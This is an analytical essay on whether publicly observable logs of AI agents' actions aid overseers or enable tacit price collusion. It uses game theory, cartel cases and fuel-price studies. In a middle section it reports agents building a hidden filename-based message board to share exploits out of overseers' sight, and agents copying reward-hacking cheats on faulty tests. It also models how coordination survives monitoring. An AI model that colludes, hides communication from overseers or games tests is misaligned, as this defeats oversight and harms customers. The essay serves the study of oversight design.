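# Does making AI agents' actions publicly observable help overseers or help the agents coordinate?

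## One record, two readers

Several merchants can offer the same product on Amazon's marketplace, and a merchant can let software set its prices. According to Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide* for developers, Amazon notifies competing sellers who subscribe whenever one of the top 20 offers for an item changes. A seller's program reads the notice, applies the seller's rule (for instance, cut the price until it reaches a floor) and submits a new price in near real time. More autonomous systems are also in use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes retailers whose pricing systems act on competitors' live prices many times a day.

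If AI agents set all the prices on such a market, and the marketplace publicly posted every price change immediately, a competition regulator could search the record for prices that rise together. A customer could use the same record to find the cheapest kettle, and each selling agent could learn within seconds that a rival had undercut it.

The selling agents can read the record too. If a rival will notice a price cut within seconds and match it, the cut wins few extra sales, so an agent has little reason to make it. If no agent cuts its price, prices can stay high without any agreement between sellers. The record that helps a regulator find this pattern may therefore also sustain it. Which effect is larger, for prices and for other things AI agents do? And can someone design the record so that it helps regulators without helping the agents coordinate?

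Reid and colleagues describe an invented case very close to this one. Several businesses sell the same goods, each tells its agent to maximise its own profit margin, and the marketplace forbids collusion. Nobody instructs the agents to coordinate. Over many adjustments, each agent finds that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its rises, and prices settle well above the competitive level. An investigator who searched for messages between the sellers would find none. The marketplace can still catch the agents from traces of their reasoning. It can also monitor all their prices together, the same prices the agents used to coordinate, and suspend agents whose rises match.

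### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with limited human supervision. The definition excludes a chatbot that answers one question but includes a system that watches a market, sets a price, looks at the sales and sets another price. Systems can be more or less agentic, and a program that always charges one cent less than the cheapest rival is near the low end. This matters for the evidence because much of what economists know about automated pricing comes from these simpler programs.

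An overseer is the developer, operator, auditor or regulator responsible for detecting and correcting harmful conduct by agents. A log is a time-stamped record of an agent's actions.

Tacit coordination means that parties keep to a jointly profitable pattern, at others' expense, without communicating an agreement. Suppose two agents sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $20, and both charge $30. If 100 buyers a day split evenly between them, each agent earns $500 a day. An agent that drops its price to $29 and takes every buyer earns $900. This price cut is a deviation, meaning a departure from the pattern for private gain. If the rival then drops its price to $21 for a month, that is a punishment, because it makes the deviation unprofitable. Repeated-game theory gives the exact conditions under which the threat of punishment is enough to keep the price high. Collusion covers any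 coordination that harms others, whether tacit or explicit, and in economics it usually depends on such a threat.

Monitoring can support or deter collusion, depending on who does it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, survey how people have fought collusion in markets and public institutions. They write that stable collusion needs close monitoring among the participants and a credible punishment for cheats, and that it thrives where monitoring by regulators, auditors and the press is weak. They also observe that transparency helps against corruption but can help firms collude by letting them watch each other's prices. A public record strengthens both kinds of monitoring, so it isn't obvious whether it would increase or reduce collusion overall.

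### Four choices and three audiences

Whoever sets up a record has to decide what goes into it, who may see it, how soon, and in how much detail. The terms "transparent" and "secret" are too coarse to describe these choices. The rules covering all four make up a disclosure regime, and the online marketplaces already have slightly different ones.

A price feed contains offers and prices, but a log of an AI agent could also include its calls to outside tools, its messages to other agents and its written reasoning. An overseer trying to work out why prices rose would want the reasoning, while a rival agent needs only the price to tell whether someone has undercut it.

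Walmart's *Buy Box event*, a documentation page for sellers' programmers, describes a notice much like Amazon's that goes only to sellers with an active offer on the item. Shoppers can look up a price on the product page, but competing sellers get the automatic feed that makes a fast reply easy.

An agent can have much less incentive to cut its price when rivals find out quickly. In the kettle market, an agent that undercuts a rival gains $2,800 if the rival finds out a week later, but only about 28 cents if the rival finds out after a minute and responds at once. Amazon lets sellers choose to receive the notices in batches covering five or ten minutes, but they can also receive them immediately.

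A feed's level of detail depends partly on how many offers it covers, 20 at Amazon and five at Walmart, and partly on how comparable those offers are. Amazon's *Notification Type Values* explains that the company ranks offers by landed price, the price plus shipping minus loyalty points, so a subscriber can compare offers on the same basis. A weekly average for the whole market would still show a regulator a trend, but an agent couldn't use it to tell which rival had changed its price.

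Three audiences might read such a record. Overseers could use it to detect misconduct, the agents' customers and counterparties to learn whom they are dealing with and on what terms, and the agents themselves to track what other agents are doing. Customers matter because they make a price cut profitable: the more of them notice it, the more sales the seller wins. But they don't automatically get the same access as sellers. Some people now use AI agents to shop for them, and Marketplace's radio report *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) describes some retail sites that accept these agents and others, including Amazon, that block them.

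A public record gives all three audiences the same contents, at the same speed and in the same detail. This makes it simple to run but hard to tailor to any one audience.

### The 2024 proposal for visibility

People's reasons for wanting to see what agents do have little to do with prices. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes an early and detailed case for visibility, which it defines as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Agents could do rather little at the time, and Chan's summary of the paper gives creating calendar events and basic web searches as examples. Chan and colleagues wrote the paper for the agents they expected to come later.

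They worry that, without a human involved, an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Other harms are slow and spread out. A hiring agent's bias, for example, may show only when someone looks at decisions across many companies. Some harms come from many agents acting at once, and an agent may also start other agents, which makes it harder to stop. They argue that with better information, governments could check whether existing rules still fit, revise those that don't, and hold the right people to account.

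Chan and colleagues propose three measures, one of which is the agent identifier. This is a mark on an agent's outputs, such as a header on a request to a bank, that shows the recipient that an AI agent is involved and perhaps which one. It can carry an "agent card" listing the developer, the user, the tools available to the agent and the results of safety tests. If people report a scam, a regulator can match the identifier to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

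Real-time monitoring means checking actions as they happen, mostly by software, and blocking the bad ones. It doesn't require a stored log, which matters to business customers with secrets to protect. It works best for clear rules, since the monitor has to recognise the problem on the spot. Some conduct looks harmless until someone combines information from several agents. The paper's example is price collusion, with correlated price movements as a possible warning sign.

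Activity logs, the remaining measure, record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The companies that run the agents and the providers of outside tools would keep these logs. Under the paper's proposal, they would log riskier activities in more detail.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge the risks. If agents act for people in most of their affairs, a log of an agent's actions is close to a log of the person's, and one company may hold the logs of many people. Governments or companies could use those logs for surveillance. Power could also concentrate if banks and websites refuse agents that lack approval, since users may then have to take whatever the approved companies offer. To limit the damage, Chan and colleagues would give each party the minimum access it needs. Some would see only totals, and others would see records with the names removed.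 Access to identifiable records would require a compelling reason or an outside adjudicator's approval. They do not recommend immediate adoption. Chan adds that information is useful only if somebody has the means to act on it.

Privacy and concentrated power are serious objections, but neither concerns what agents might do with the information. The paper treats collusion as something that monitoring could catch. It also suggests that detecting risks from groups of agents may require identifiers that other agents can see. That is sensible if the other agents will report trouble, but much less so if they profit from it.

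### Coordination outside pricing

The same logic applies without money. Two coding agents that review each other's work could each approve the other's forbidden shortcuts, and they jointly benefit most if both stay silent. If one deviates by honestly reporting the other to the overseer, the other might punish it by reporting it in return. A log of who reported whom gives the overseer useful evidence, but if the agents can read it too, they can identify the informer.

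Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, describes a real incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity tests. The agents shared exploits through a hidden message board they had made from filenames inside a package manager. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers' participation as grounds for continuing. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these tests, and at one point it cleared the board without detecting it; the agents later rebuilt it. The agents could therefore observe one another while the overseers observed very little, which is about the least favourable arrangement for oversight. The incident also shows that withholding an official log from agents does not guarantee that they stay ignorant of each other.

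Agents can also copy what they see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Of the agents who saw in the shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This was imitation rather than tacit coordination, since no threat of punishment sustained it, but the harm still spread through a shared record. Warnings spread too. In one comparison, an honest teammate's message cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 in 84 to 18. Results from other settings are similarly mixed. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) found that disclosing conduct to every agent mostly lowered group earnings once one member was free-riding and paying off the leader.

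People often want agents to coordinate, so overseers can't always just keep them from observing each other. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. The gain from sharing was modest. On Anderson's reading of the results, the agents found about as many vulnerabilities as separate agents find with the same amount of computation. The need for coordination is clearer in other cases. Reid and colleagues treat miscoordination as a failure in its own right, as when two companies' agents exchange a field labelled "deadline" but interpret it differently.

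Agents may also need to observe each other to enforce norms. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) start with marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete for attention, and look to enforced norms like those in human societies. An agent can hardly help enforce a norm against conduct it cannot see. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing all coordination would also deter legitimate coordination, and that telling legitimate from illegitimate coordination depends heavily on context.

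### What each kind of evidence can contribute

*AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, accepts that advanced AI systems told to maximise profits may learn to reach coordinated outcomes without any human intending it. It sorts the evidence into theory, experiments and case studies, which bear on different parts of the question.

Theory can identify which features of a disclosure regime should matter and in which direction. For example, it can explain why publishing agents' actions after a week has different effects from publishing them after a minute. But it cannot show how often real agents find a coordinated pattern or whether they would stick to it.

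Market records show how real sellers and customers behaved with both effects of disclosure operating at once. The best come from cases where governments ordered sellers to publish prices, because researchers can compare places where the order applied with places where it did not. Other field studies are harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examines repricing software in online retail and finds that market prices fell by 9.67% when firms began to use it. Some software companies then developed strategies that regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. When a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted such a strategy, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%, although the resulting price cycles were still relatively rare. Both results concern software that can already observe rivals' prices, so they don't isolate the effect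 of observing them.

Experiments can isolate the effect of observability because the experimenter decides what each participant sees. Laboratory markets with human players do this by controlling who sees prices. Experiments with AI agents test the systems in question, but the tasks are artificial and the results vary by model. In Vaid's study, most of the models copied cheats that had been accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test instead.

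Courts and regulators have had to rule on which information competitors may share, in real industries and with companies arguing the other side. Their rulings aren't measurements, but they address a problem similar to deciding which parts of a log an agent may read.

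## What repeated-game theory predicts

### Secret price cuts

Sellers who would all profit from high prices often fail to maintain them. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) attributes this to poor information. A seller that secretly cuts its price earns more than one that keeps it high, so high prices last only if the other sellers can detect the cuts and match them. If they detect cuts slowly or only occasionally, the sellers have to keep prices close to the competitive level, where cheating gains little.

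Rivals are more likely to discover a secret discount when more customers receive it. If each of them has a 1% chance of tipping off a rival, the probability of discovery is 63% with 100 customers and nearly 100% with 1,000. Stigler therefore expected secret discounts to go to a few large buyers while small buyers paid the collusive price.

When prices are hidden, sellers have to infer rivals' price cuts from the customers they lose. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. A player who loses 20 of 50 rounds, when 15 would be normal, may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000 should suspect the die. Pooling data also makes secret cuts easier to detect. In one of Stigler's examples, with ten sellers and 100 buyers, a seller could secretly raise its sales by about 50% before rivals looking only at their own losses became suspicious. If the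 nine rivals pooled their figures, the limit fell to about 29%.

A public record can do this pooling for them. Some governments buy through sealed bids, then open them in public and reveal every bidder's name and price. This lets colluding bidders see who has undercut the agreed price, and Stigler called it "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". But records can also work against a cartel. Stigler thought that fixing market shares was probably the most efficient protection against secret price cuts, but noted that the authorities can usually detect it easily from output records.

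### The stability condition

The two kettle sellers can show how much a quick response matters. Suppose each agent earns $500 a day when both charge $30, $900 if it undercuts alone, and $200 under ordinary competition. An agent that cares only about today will undercut, but one that also cares about later days has to weigh the extra $400 against what its rival will do next.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to a payoff one period later. If both agents hold back for ever, each gets 10 now, 10δ from the next period, 10δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Now let one agent undercut, and let L be the detection lag, the number of periods before its rival can respond. The deviator earns 18 in each of those L periods. The rival then drops to the competitive price and stays there, so the deviator earns 4 in every later period. Its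 total is

[18(1 − δ^L) + 4δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Holding back pays at least as well when 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ^L, which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) = 0.571.

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the same condition for any set of payoffs. They call the one-period gain from deviating the temptation (here 18 − 10 = 8) and the loss per period once competition returns the deterrence (here 10 − 4 = 6). The threshold is the temptation divided by the sum of the two, here 8/14.

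At δ = 0.9, agents can sustain coordination with a lag of five periods (0.9^5 = 0.590) but not six (0.9^6 = 0.531). This looks encouraging for proposals to publish agents' logs with a delay.

But the delay that this condition requires depends on how long a period is. If a period is a day, δ = 0.9 means that the agent values a dollar a month from now at about four cents, and few businesses are that impatient. If a period is a year, a deviation pays only if it goes unanswered for about 5.3 years, so publishing a log a week or a month late would hardly matter. Delay must therefore usually work by making deviations hard to attribute, so that when the log comes out, the agents can't tell who deviated, or whether anybody did.

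This calculation assumes a punishment that never ends, and delayed detection matters more if agents soon stop punishing. A deviator that goes unnoticed for a week gains 7 × 8 = 56, and a price war then costs it 6 a day, so the war has to last about ten days to cancel the gain. Experiments would have to show whether AI agents punish for that long, or at all.

Meeting the condition also means only that a pattern can last once agents are in it. Patient agents can sustain many patterns, from full collusion to none, and Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that the parties must somehow arrive at the same one. They argue that statements about future intentions help firms settle on a pattern, while records of past conduct help them police it. A log of completed actions mainly helps with policing, although agents might also learn a pattern by watching it. If the most profitable pattern is too fragile,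 a milder form of collusion may still last.

### Uncertain detection and false alarms

Now suppose the rival notices a one-period deviation only with probability q, and if it does, punishes forever from the next period. The deviator gains 8 today and risks losing 6 in every later period. At δ = 0.9 those later losses are worth 54 today, so coordination can last only if 54q ≥ 8, or q ≥ 0.148.

This requirement is very weak when agents are patient. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and prices reset daily, the agents need only about a one in 2,600 chance of noticing each day's deviation. In this model, they could still coordinate even if an overseer blurred the log until they noticed only one deviation in a hundred.

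The model leaves out mistakes in the other direction, where agents punish a rival that hasn't cheated. An agent whose sales fall may not know whether a rival cheated or demand was weak. Firms face this uncertainty in Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), because they can't see each other's output, only a market price that also moves with demand. They can still collude by starting a price war whenever the price falls below a trigger level and returning to the collusive output after a while. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger and sets off a price war anyway. The firms can't excuse these low prices, because then a firm could cheat without being punished.

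The kettle numbers show how expensive this is. Let a be the probability of a false alarm in a period when nobody deviates, let q now be the probability of an alarm when somebody does, and let K be what a price war costs each agent. To deter a deviation, the extra risk of war must outweigh the gain, so (q − a)K must be at least 8. But wars also break out by accident, at an average cost of aK per period. Putting these together, the most that each agent can average is

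10 − 8/(q/a − 1).

Each agent can average 8 if an alarm is five times as likely after a deviation as without one, 6 if it is three times as likely, and 4 if it is two and a third times as likely. An average of 4 is no better than competing. Shorter wars don't raise these averages, because they deter less. Greater patience doesn't raise them either, because the formula doesn't depend on δ.

The quality of the agents' evidence can matter a great deal, even when they are likely to notice a deviation. An overseer who wants to weaken the agents' monitoring of each other should try to make honest conduct look like deviation in whatever the agents can see.

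Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study two firms that sell identical goods, choose how much to produce, and observe a noisy price. They prove that collusion is impossible when noisy information arrives continuously without sudden events, firms can respond to it quickly, and the signals depend only on total supply, so nobody can tell which firm overproduced.

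Fast responses help firms collude when everyone sees everything, but they can undo collusion when the evidence is imperfect. A firm that responds every minute must also judge every minute, on a minute's worth of evidence. Shortening the interval a hundredfold cuts the gain from one deviation a hundredfold, but it cuts the chance of a false alarm only about tenfold. The firms end up fighting so often that they lose everything they gained by colluding. In the kettle formula, q/a falls towards 1.

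Waiting to judge a whole month at once works only if the firms can't react before the month is over. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that if the firms watch the price in the meantime, one that sees high prices early in the month knows that an alarm is now unlikely and starts to overproduce. Its rival expects this and overproduces from the start.

The cartel in lysine, an amino acid, seems to have learned this from experience. It first set a target price. When prices fell, the European members blamed the American firm ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but they couldn't tell from a low price alone who was responsible. The members then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, which was slower than watching the market price but showed who had exceeded their share. A company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little.

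Slower disclosure may not always be safer. A live feed of market totals comes close to the conditions under which Sannikov and Skrzypacz find collusion impossible. A monthly report of each agent's conduct is the kind of information the lysine cartel worked to collect. Sannikov and Skrzypacz credit Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) with first showing that frequent action can hurt collusion. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) cite another result from the 1991 paper, that delaying information can help the parties cooperate. Evidence that arrives in a batch allows a better test of whether anyone has cheated than evidence that arrives piece by piece, and the parties can't exploit evidence they have not yet seen.

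The impossibility result depends on information being gradual and anonymous. If bad news arrives as separate events, such as an alert that somebody has broken the pattern, some collusion can survive however fast the parties move. Amazon's notices of changed offers are much closer to this case than to a drifting average. The general idea behind the impossibility result has some laboratory support. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players had to wait before changing their output, and found that quick reactions no longer helped collusion once price information was noisy.

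### Adding an overseer

None of these models includes anyone trying to stop the collusion. Suppose an overseer also reads the record, and in each period has probability p of finding the collusion and ending it for good. Once it ends, the agents compete and earn 4 each.

For the agents, this is like caring less about the future, since the profitable pattern may not be there next period. The overseer effectively reduces their discount factor from δ to δ(1 − p). If the overseer is just as likely to step in while a hidden deviation is under way, the stability condition becomes

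[δ(1 − p)]^L ≥ 0.571.

At δ = 0.9 and a lag of one period, coordination unravels only if p exceeds 0.365. An overseer who has a one in three chance of ending the pattern every single period still can't make the agents abandon it. With longer lags, much weaker oversight is enough:

| Detection lag among agents (periods) | Chance per period above which the overseer makes coordination unravel |
|---|---|
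| 1 | 36.5% |
| 2 | 16.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 6 | coordination fails without an overseer |

Publishing a log can change both the overseer's chance of detecting coordination and the time agents take to respond to a deviation. Suppose the agents take four periods to notice a deviation, and an overseer with private access to the log has a 5% chance per period of finding the coordination. That exceeds the 3.4% limit for stable coordination at that delay, so coordination breaks down. If the overseer publishes the log, journalists, customers and researchers help search it, and the chance of detection rises to 20%. But the agents now respond to a deviation after one period, which makes coordination stable despite the higher chance of detection.

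With other numbers, publication would help the overseer more than the agents. If it shortened the agents' lag only from four periods to three, a rise in the overseer's detection rate from 2% to 10% would break a stable pattern. We can't use the theory to predict whether publication helps or harms on balance until somebody measures how much it shortens the lag and how much it improves detection.

How long a pattern of coordination lasts matters as well as how stable it is. A pattern that faces a 20% chance of discovery per period lasts five periods on average, and customers may prefer that to a fragile pattern that nobody is looking for. This assumes that the agents don't resume coordinating after the overseer leaves. If they do, the overseer is less effective than in the model.

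When agents are patient (δ close to 1), the overseer breaks up their coordination only if it has at least a 43% chance of stepping in before a deviator's rivals can respond. If the rivals are programs that respond within a minute, no regulator will step in quickly enough.

Fines avoid this problem. With δ = 0.9 and a one-period lag, as before, fining each coordinating agent 20 on discovery lowers the probability of discovery needed to make the pattern unravel from 0.365 to 0.141. This assumes that an agent escapes the fine if it breaks the pattern in the period of discovery. If the overseer fines that agent too, the figure is 0.167, so sparing deviators makes the pattern easier to break. Larger fines can work even when investigations are slow. If 0.9 is again a yearly discount factor and the agents reset prices daily, a fine equal to a year's extra profit from coordinating makes the pattern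 unravel if the overseer finds it at least about once a year on average, even if rivals respond to every price cut within a day.

So an overseer has to act very quickly if it can only switch the agents off or order them to stop, but it can act more slowly if it can impose penalties that the agents or their operators care about. Those penalties must affect what the agents do. A fine on a company does so only if the company then changes its agent, or if the agent already takes the company's fines into account.

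### Why colluders sometimes prefer secrecy

So far, better information about one another has helped the agents. More generally, when colluders rely only on public signals and everyone can see market conditions, a more precise public signal can never reduce what they can achieve, because they can always agree to respond as if it were as vague as before. Sugaya and Wolitzky trace this result to Kandori (1992) and then show how it can fail.

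Some cartels in European Commission cases kept members from seeing one another's individual sales. At meetings of the isostatic graphite cartel, members passed round a calculator, each entered its own sales, and everyone saw only the total. The copper plumbing tubes cartel used to circulate a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries by country, but from January 1998 it took figures from a statistical bureau that gave members only totals. These cartels were already plainly illegal, so the precautions are hard to explain as attempts to stay within the law.

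Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation is that detailed information also helps anyone who wants to cheat. They illustrate this with an old story about two sellers who must each bring either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Without a weather forecast, one brings ice cream, the other brings umbrellas, and each expects half of the monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever will sell, and competition reduces their profit.

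Their main theorem concerns cartels that divide up territory. Each firm has a home market in which it has a cost advantage, and the cartel requires each firm to sell only there. The theorem assumes that a firm can always tell when an outsider sells in its home market, that it needs no information from other markets to set its own best price, and that all firms can observe costs, which lets them punish a cheat as harshly as possible. It also assumes a more technical condition about how signals combine. Under these conditions, information about rivals' prices and sales does not help firms keep to the agreement, but a firm that wants to cheat can use it to choose which market to invade and when. The more precise the information, the more patient the firms must be for the arrangement to last. Wolitzky told MIT News, in *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, that a firm tempted to enter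 a market "can do it better" if it has information about that market.

Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that the conditions are demanding. In a variant where firms don't always notice an invasion, collusion is easiest with an intermediate level of information, because firms need some information to catch cheats but too much makes cheating easier. They also show that secrecy can help colluders when market conditions never change, but the discount factors in their proof lie between 0.148 and 0.149. They note that more complicated strategies can widen this range. In a separate paper, they find that full transparency is best for colluders in some of the most common textbook models of competition.

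The historical evidence is suggestive at most. In the survey that Sugaya and Wolitzky use, three of the four cartels that relied heavily on coarse information also divided up markets, compared with ten of the other 20. The difference is not statistically significant. A simpler explanation for the coarse information is that firms may be more willing to report their true sales if competitors will see only the total. Sugaya and Wolitzky reply that some cartels could audit their members' books anyway.

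*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) describes a clearer case, in which a ring of contractors in Kumatori, Japan, took turns winning the town's building contracts. The lowest sealed bid won each auction, and the ring decided in advance whose bid that would be. The designated winner wants to bid high, but a high bid tempts the others to undercut it.

Suppose the work costs nothing, the town will pay at most 100, and a designated loser values its future in the ring at 60. If the losers know the winner's planned bid, it can't safely exceed 60. If it were 70, for example, a loser could bid 69 and gain more than it would lose by leaving the ring. Now suppose the winner draws its bid at random and keeps it secret, with probability 60/b that it bids at least b, for any b between 60 and 100. A loser that bids 80 wins three times out of four, and one that bids 90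 wins two times out of three, so either earns 60 on average. No bid does better, so a loser gains nothing by undercutting. The winner's average bid is about 91 instead of 60. Secret random bidding helps the ring only when the job is big enough to tempt the losers. For small jobs, the winner can announce a bid at the town's maximum without giving the losers a reason to undercut it.

The ring behaved much as this predicts. In August 2006 the town auctioned a housing project about 17 times the size of the ring's usual jobs. The designated winner, Imakatsu Construction, had the ring collect the other bidders' copies of the project plans, which made it hard for them to estimate costs. On the day of the auction, a go-between showed each of them a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen and kept Imakatsu's bid secret. Imakatsu bid 630 million, and the next bid was 705 million. The gap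 was 11.4% of the maximum price, compared with an average of under 1% in the other auctions. According to the court, the conspirators chose the high losing bids to stop the others from guessing the winning one. In the later journal version, Kawai and colleagues calibrate their model to the ring's bids and estimate that randomising may increase the firms' profits by about 56%.

Both results concern only information that helps a cheat predict what its partners are about to do. In Kawai and colleagues' model, all bids become public after the auction, and the ring needs this to punish cheats. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's, information about past sales endangers the cartel because it helps predict current demand. If demand in one period is unrelated to demand in the next, that danger disappears and their example favours full transparency within the cartel.

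So colluders may do best with secret plans and a prompt, reliable record of what everyone has just done. A log of AI agents' completed actions would provide that record. A log of their written reasoning could also reveal their plans, which might disrupt a collusive pattern if rival agents could read it in time. Relying on this would be risky, because an agent could just as well use its written reasoning to reassure the others. Hiding the log would do little to protect collusion on ordinary posted prices, since a kettle seller that wants to undercut a rival can read the rival's price on the product page.

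### Customers who can see the prices

The effect of informing customers is uncertain for a different reason. A price cut is profitable only if customers notice it, so a record that only sellers can read, like Walmart's notices, speeds up punishment without making the cut more profitable. But an agent that can't see its rivals' prices has in effect committed itself not to match them.

Letting customers see prices makes undercutting more profitable, which weakens collusion. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that it also makes ordinary competition fiercer. Sellers then have more to lose if collusion breaks down, which helps sustain it. The net effect depends on whether the gain from undercutting or the loss from a breakdown grows faster as prices become easier to see.

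In the kettle example, small differences in profits can determine whether better-informed customers make collusion harder or easier to sustain. If they raise a lone deviator's profit from 18 to 20 and lower each agent's profit under competition from 4 to 3, the threshold for δ^L rises from 0.571 to 10/17, or 0.588, and collusion becomes slightly harder. If competitive profit falls to 2 instead, the threshold falls from 0.571 to 10/18, or 0.556, and collusion becomes slightly easier.

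Neither change is large, and the threshold leaves out the lower prices that informed customers get when sellers are not colluding. Overgaard and Møllgaard conclude that sweeping policy statements are unwarranted. Still, if sellers will have fast, comparable data anyway, there seems to be little case for keeping it from customers.

### Watching what an agent does and watching what results

In a large class of problems, extra information about an agent never hurts the overseer. Holmström (1979) showed this for a principal, meaning someone who delegates work to an agent, who wants to motivate effort and can tie pay to what they observe.

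*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) models an agent who is an expert and cares about its reputation. Nobody, including the expert, knows its ability for sure, and the principal can't bind it with a long-term contract. The principal observes either the consequences of the expert's decision alone or the decision as well.

In Prat's example, the world is in one of two equally likely states, here called "unusual" and "ordinary", and the expert succeeds if its action matches the state. Half of all experts are good. A good expert always recognises the unusual state but can only guess in the ordinary one, and a bad expert guesses in both. An expert that privately sees signs of the unusual state therefore has a 3/5 probability of being good, compared with 1/3 for an expert that sees signs of the ordinary state.

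If the principal sees the action, every expert wants to look like one that has spotted something unusual. An expert with evidence for the ordinary state has a reason to ignore it and act as if the state were unusual. Since every expert has this incentive, the action conveys no information, and the principal learns nothing about who is good. Experts succeed half of the time. If the principal sees only success or failure, an expert looks best by being right, so it follows its evidence. It succeeds five times out of eight, and its record reveals something about its ability.

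Watching experts' actions therefore leaves the principal with worse decisions and makes it harder to tell good experts from bad ones. Prat shows that this happens only under certain conditions on what experts can know. A later paper, *Costly transparency*, finds that observing consequences can also hurt the principal when some mistakes are worse than others.

Something similar could happen with AI agents, even if they don't care about their reputations, if developers train them on how sensible their logs look or operators replace agents whose logs look strange. Agents would then tend to do what a reviewer expects a competent agent to do, even when they have evidence that it is wrong. This could also make collusion harder to find, because independent agents that all choose the expected action would behave alike.

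Prat's argument warns against using logs to decide which agents are clever. It doesn't justify withholding them from an overseer who is looking for forbidden conduct, because an agent can get a good result by forbidden means, and an overseer who sees only the result will miss it. Prat also separates this argument from a more familiar reason for secrecy, that outsiders may exploit what the principal sees. For example, if a US mutual fund published its holdings immediately, competitors could copy or anticipate its trades. A proposal for more frequent disclosure therefore allowed a delay, usually of sixty days, so investors would still see what their fund had bought, but only after the information had lost most of its value to rival traders.

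## What happened when governments published fuel prices

Several governments have ordered petrol stations to report their prices to a website that drivers, rival stations and regulators can all read. These sites are the existing public records most similar to a public log of AI agents' prices, and some have run long enough for economists to measure what happened.

Fuel suits this kind of study because petrol is much the same everywhere and wholesale prices are easy to find, so a researcher can estimate a station's margin (its price minus its cost per litre). But margins also change for reasons unrelated to any website, such as swings in the oil price. Most of the studies account for this with difference-in-differences, which takes the change in margins where a rule applied and subtracts the change over the same months where it did not. If margins rise by five cents in a city with a new website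 and by three cents in cities without one, the estimated effect is two cents. The method assumes that margins in the city would otherwise have changed by the same amount as in the others, so the estimate depends heavily on which cities the researcher chooses for comparison.

### Perth's Thursday price rises

Western Australia's government introduced the Fuelwatch scheme in January 2001. Every station must submit its next day's price by 2 pm. The government posts all the prices online from 2:30 pm, and each station must charge its submitted price for 24 hours from 6 am the next day. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied about 1.6 million of these prices, from 687 stations in Perth between 2001 and the start of 2015.

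Under this rule, the detection lag between sellers is one day. A chain that undercuts its rivals gets one day of extra sales, because they have already locked in their prices for that day. With a lag that short, patient sellers can easily meet the stability condition for coordination. Even so, margins averaged under five Australian cents a litre until March 2010. The sellers could probably have sustained a more profitable pricing arrangement for years, but they hadn't yet settled on one.

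Prices in Perth followed a sawtooth pattern. Most stations raised their prices by about 11 cents at around the same time, then undercut one another a little every day until their margins were almost gone. Then one station had to raise its price first, which was expensive because the 24-hour rule held it to the high price for a full day while its rivals stayed cheaper. The rises came one to five weeks apart.

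BP, the largest chain, had about 22% of the stations and a history of raising prices first. In April 2009, after a swing in the oil price had disrupted the price cycle, BP restarted it by raising prices at all its stations on Wednesdays. Fuelwatch's timetable made it easy for rivals to follow, because BP's Wednesday prices went online on Tuesday afternoon and rivals had until 2 pm on Wednesday to submit their prices for Thursday. They raised their prices on Thursdays.

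In August Caltex moved its weekly price rise to Friday, and the other chains except BP followed. BP kept raising its prices on Wednesdays for four months, which left them 10 to 15% above its rivals' for two days of every week. In December it moved to Fridays too. Without a leader, the price cycle became erratic and stayed that way until February 2010.

Then, for one week in March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday rise and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week BP went back to leading on Wednesday, but at only some of its stations, and Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised their prices on Thursday, which became the usual day for price rises.

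About ten weeks later, BP again did not raise prices on Wednesday. Byrne and de Roos interpret this as an experiment to see whether the others would raise prices on Thursday without its lead. Caltex did, at 33 stations. The two supermarket chains, Woolworths and Coles, waited until Friday, which showed BP that they still needed its signal. BP resumed leading the following Wednesday with 17 stations. It ran five more of these experiments, and in the next two the supermarkets raised their prices on Thursday without the signal. BP gradually led with fewer stations and stopped altogether in August 2012. By then all the chains were raising prices on the same day, although none of them could see the others' prices before submitting its own.

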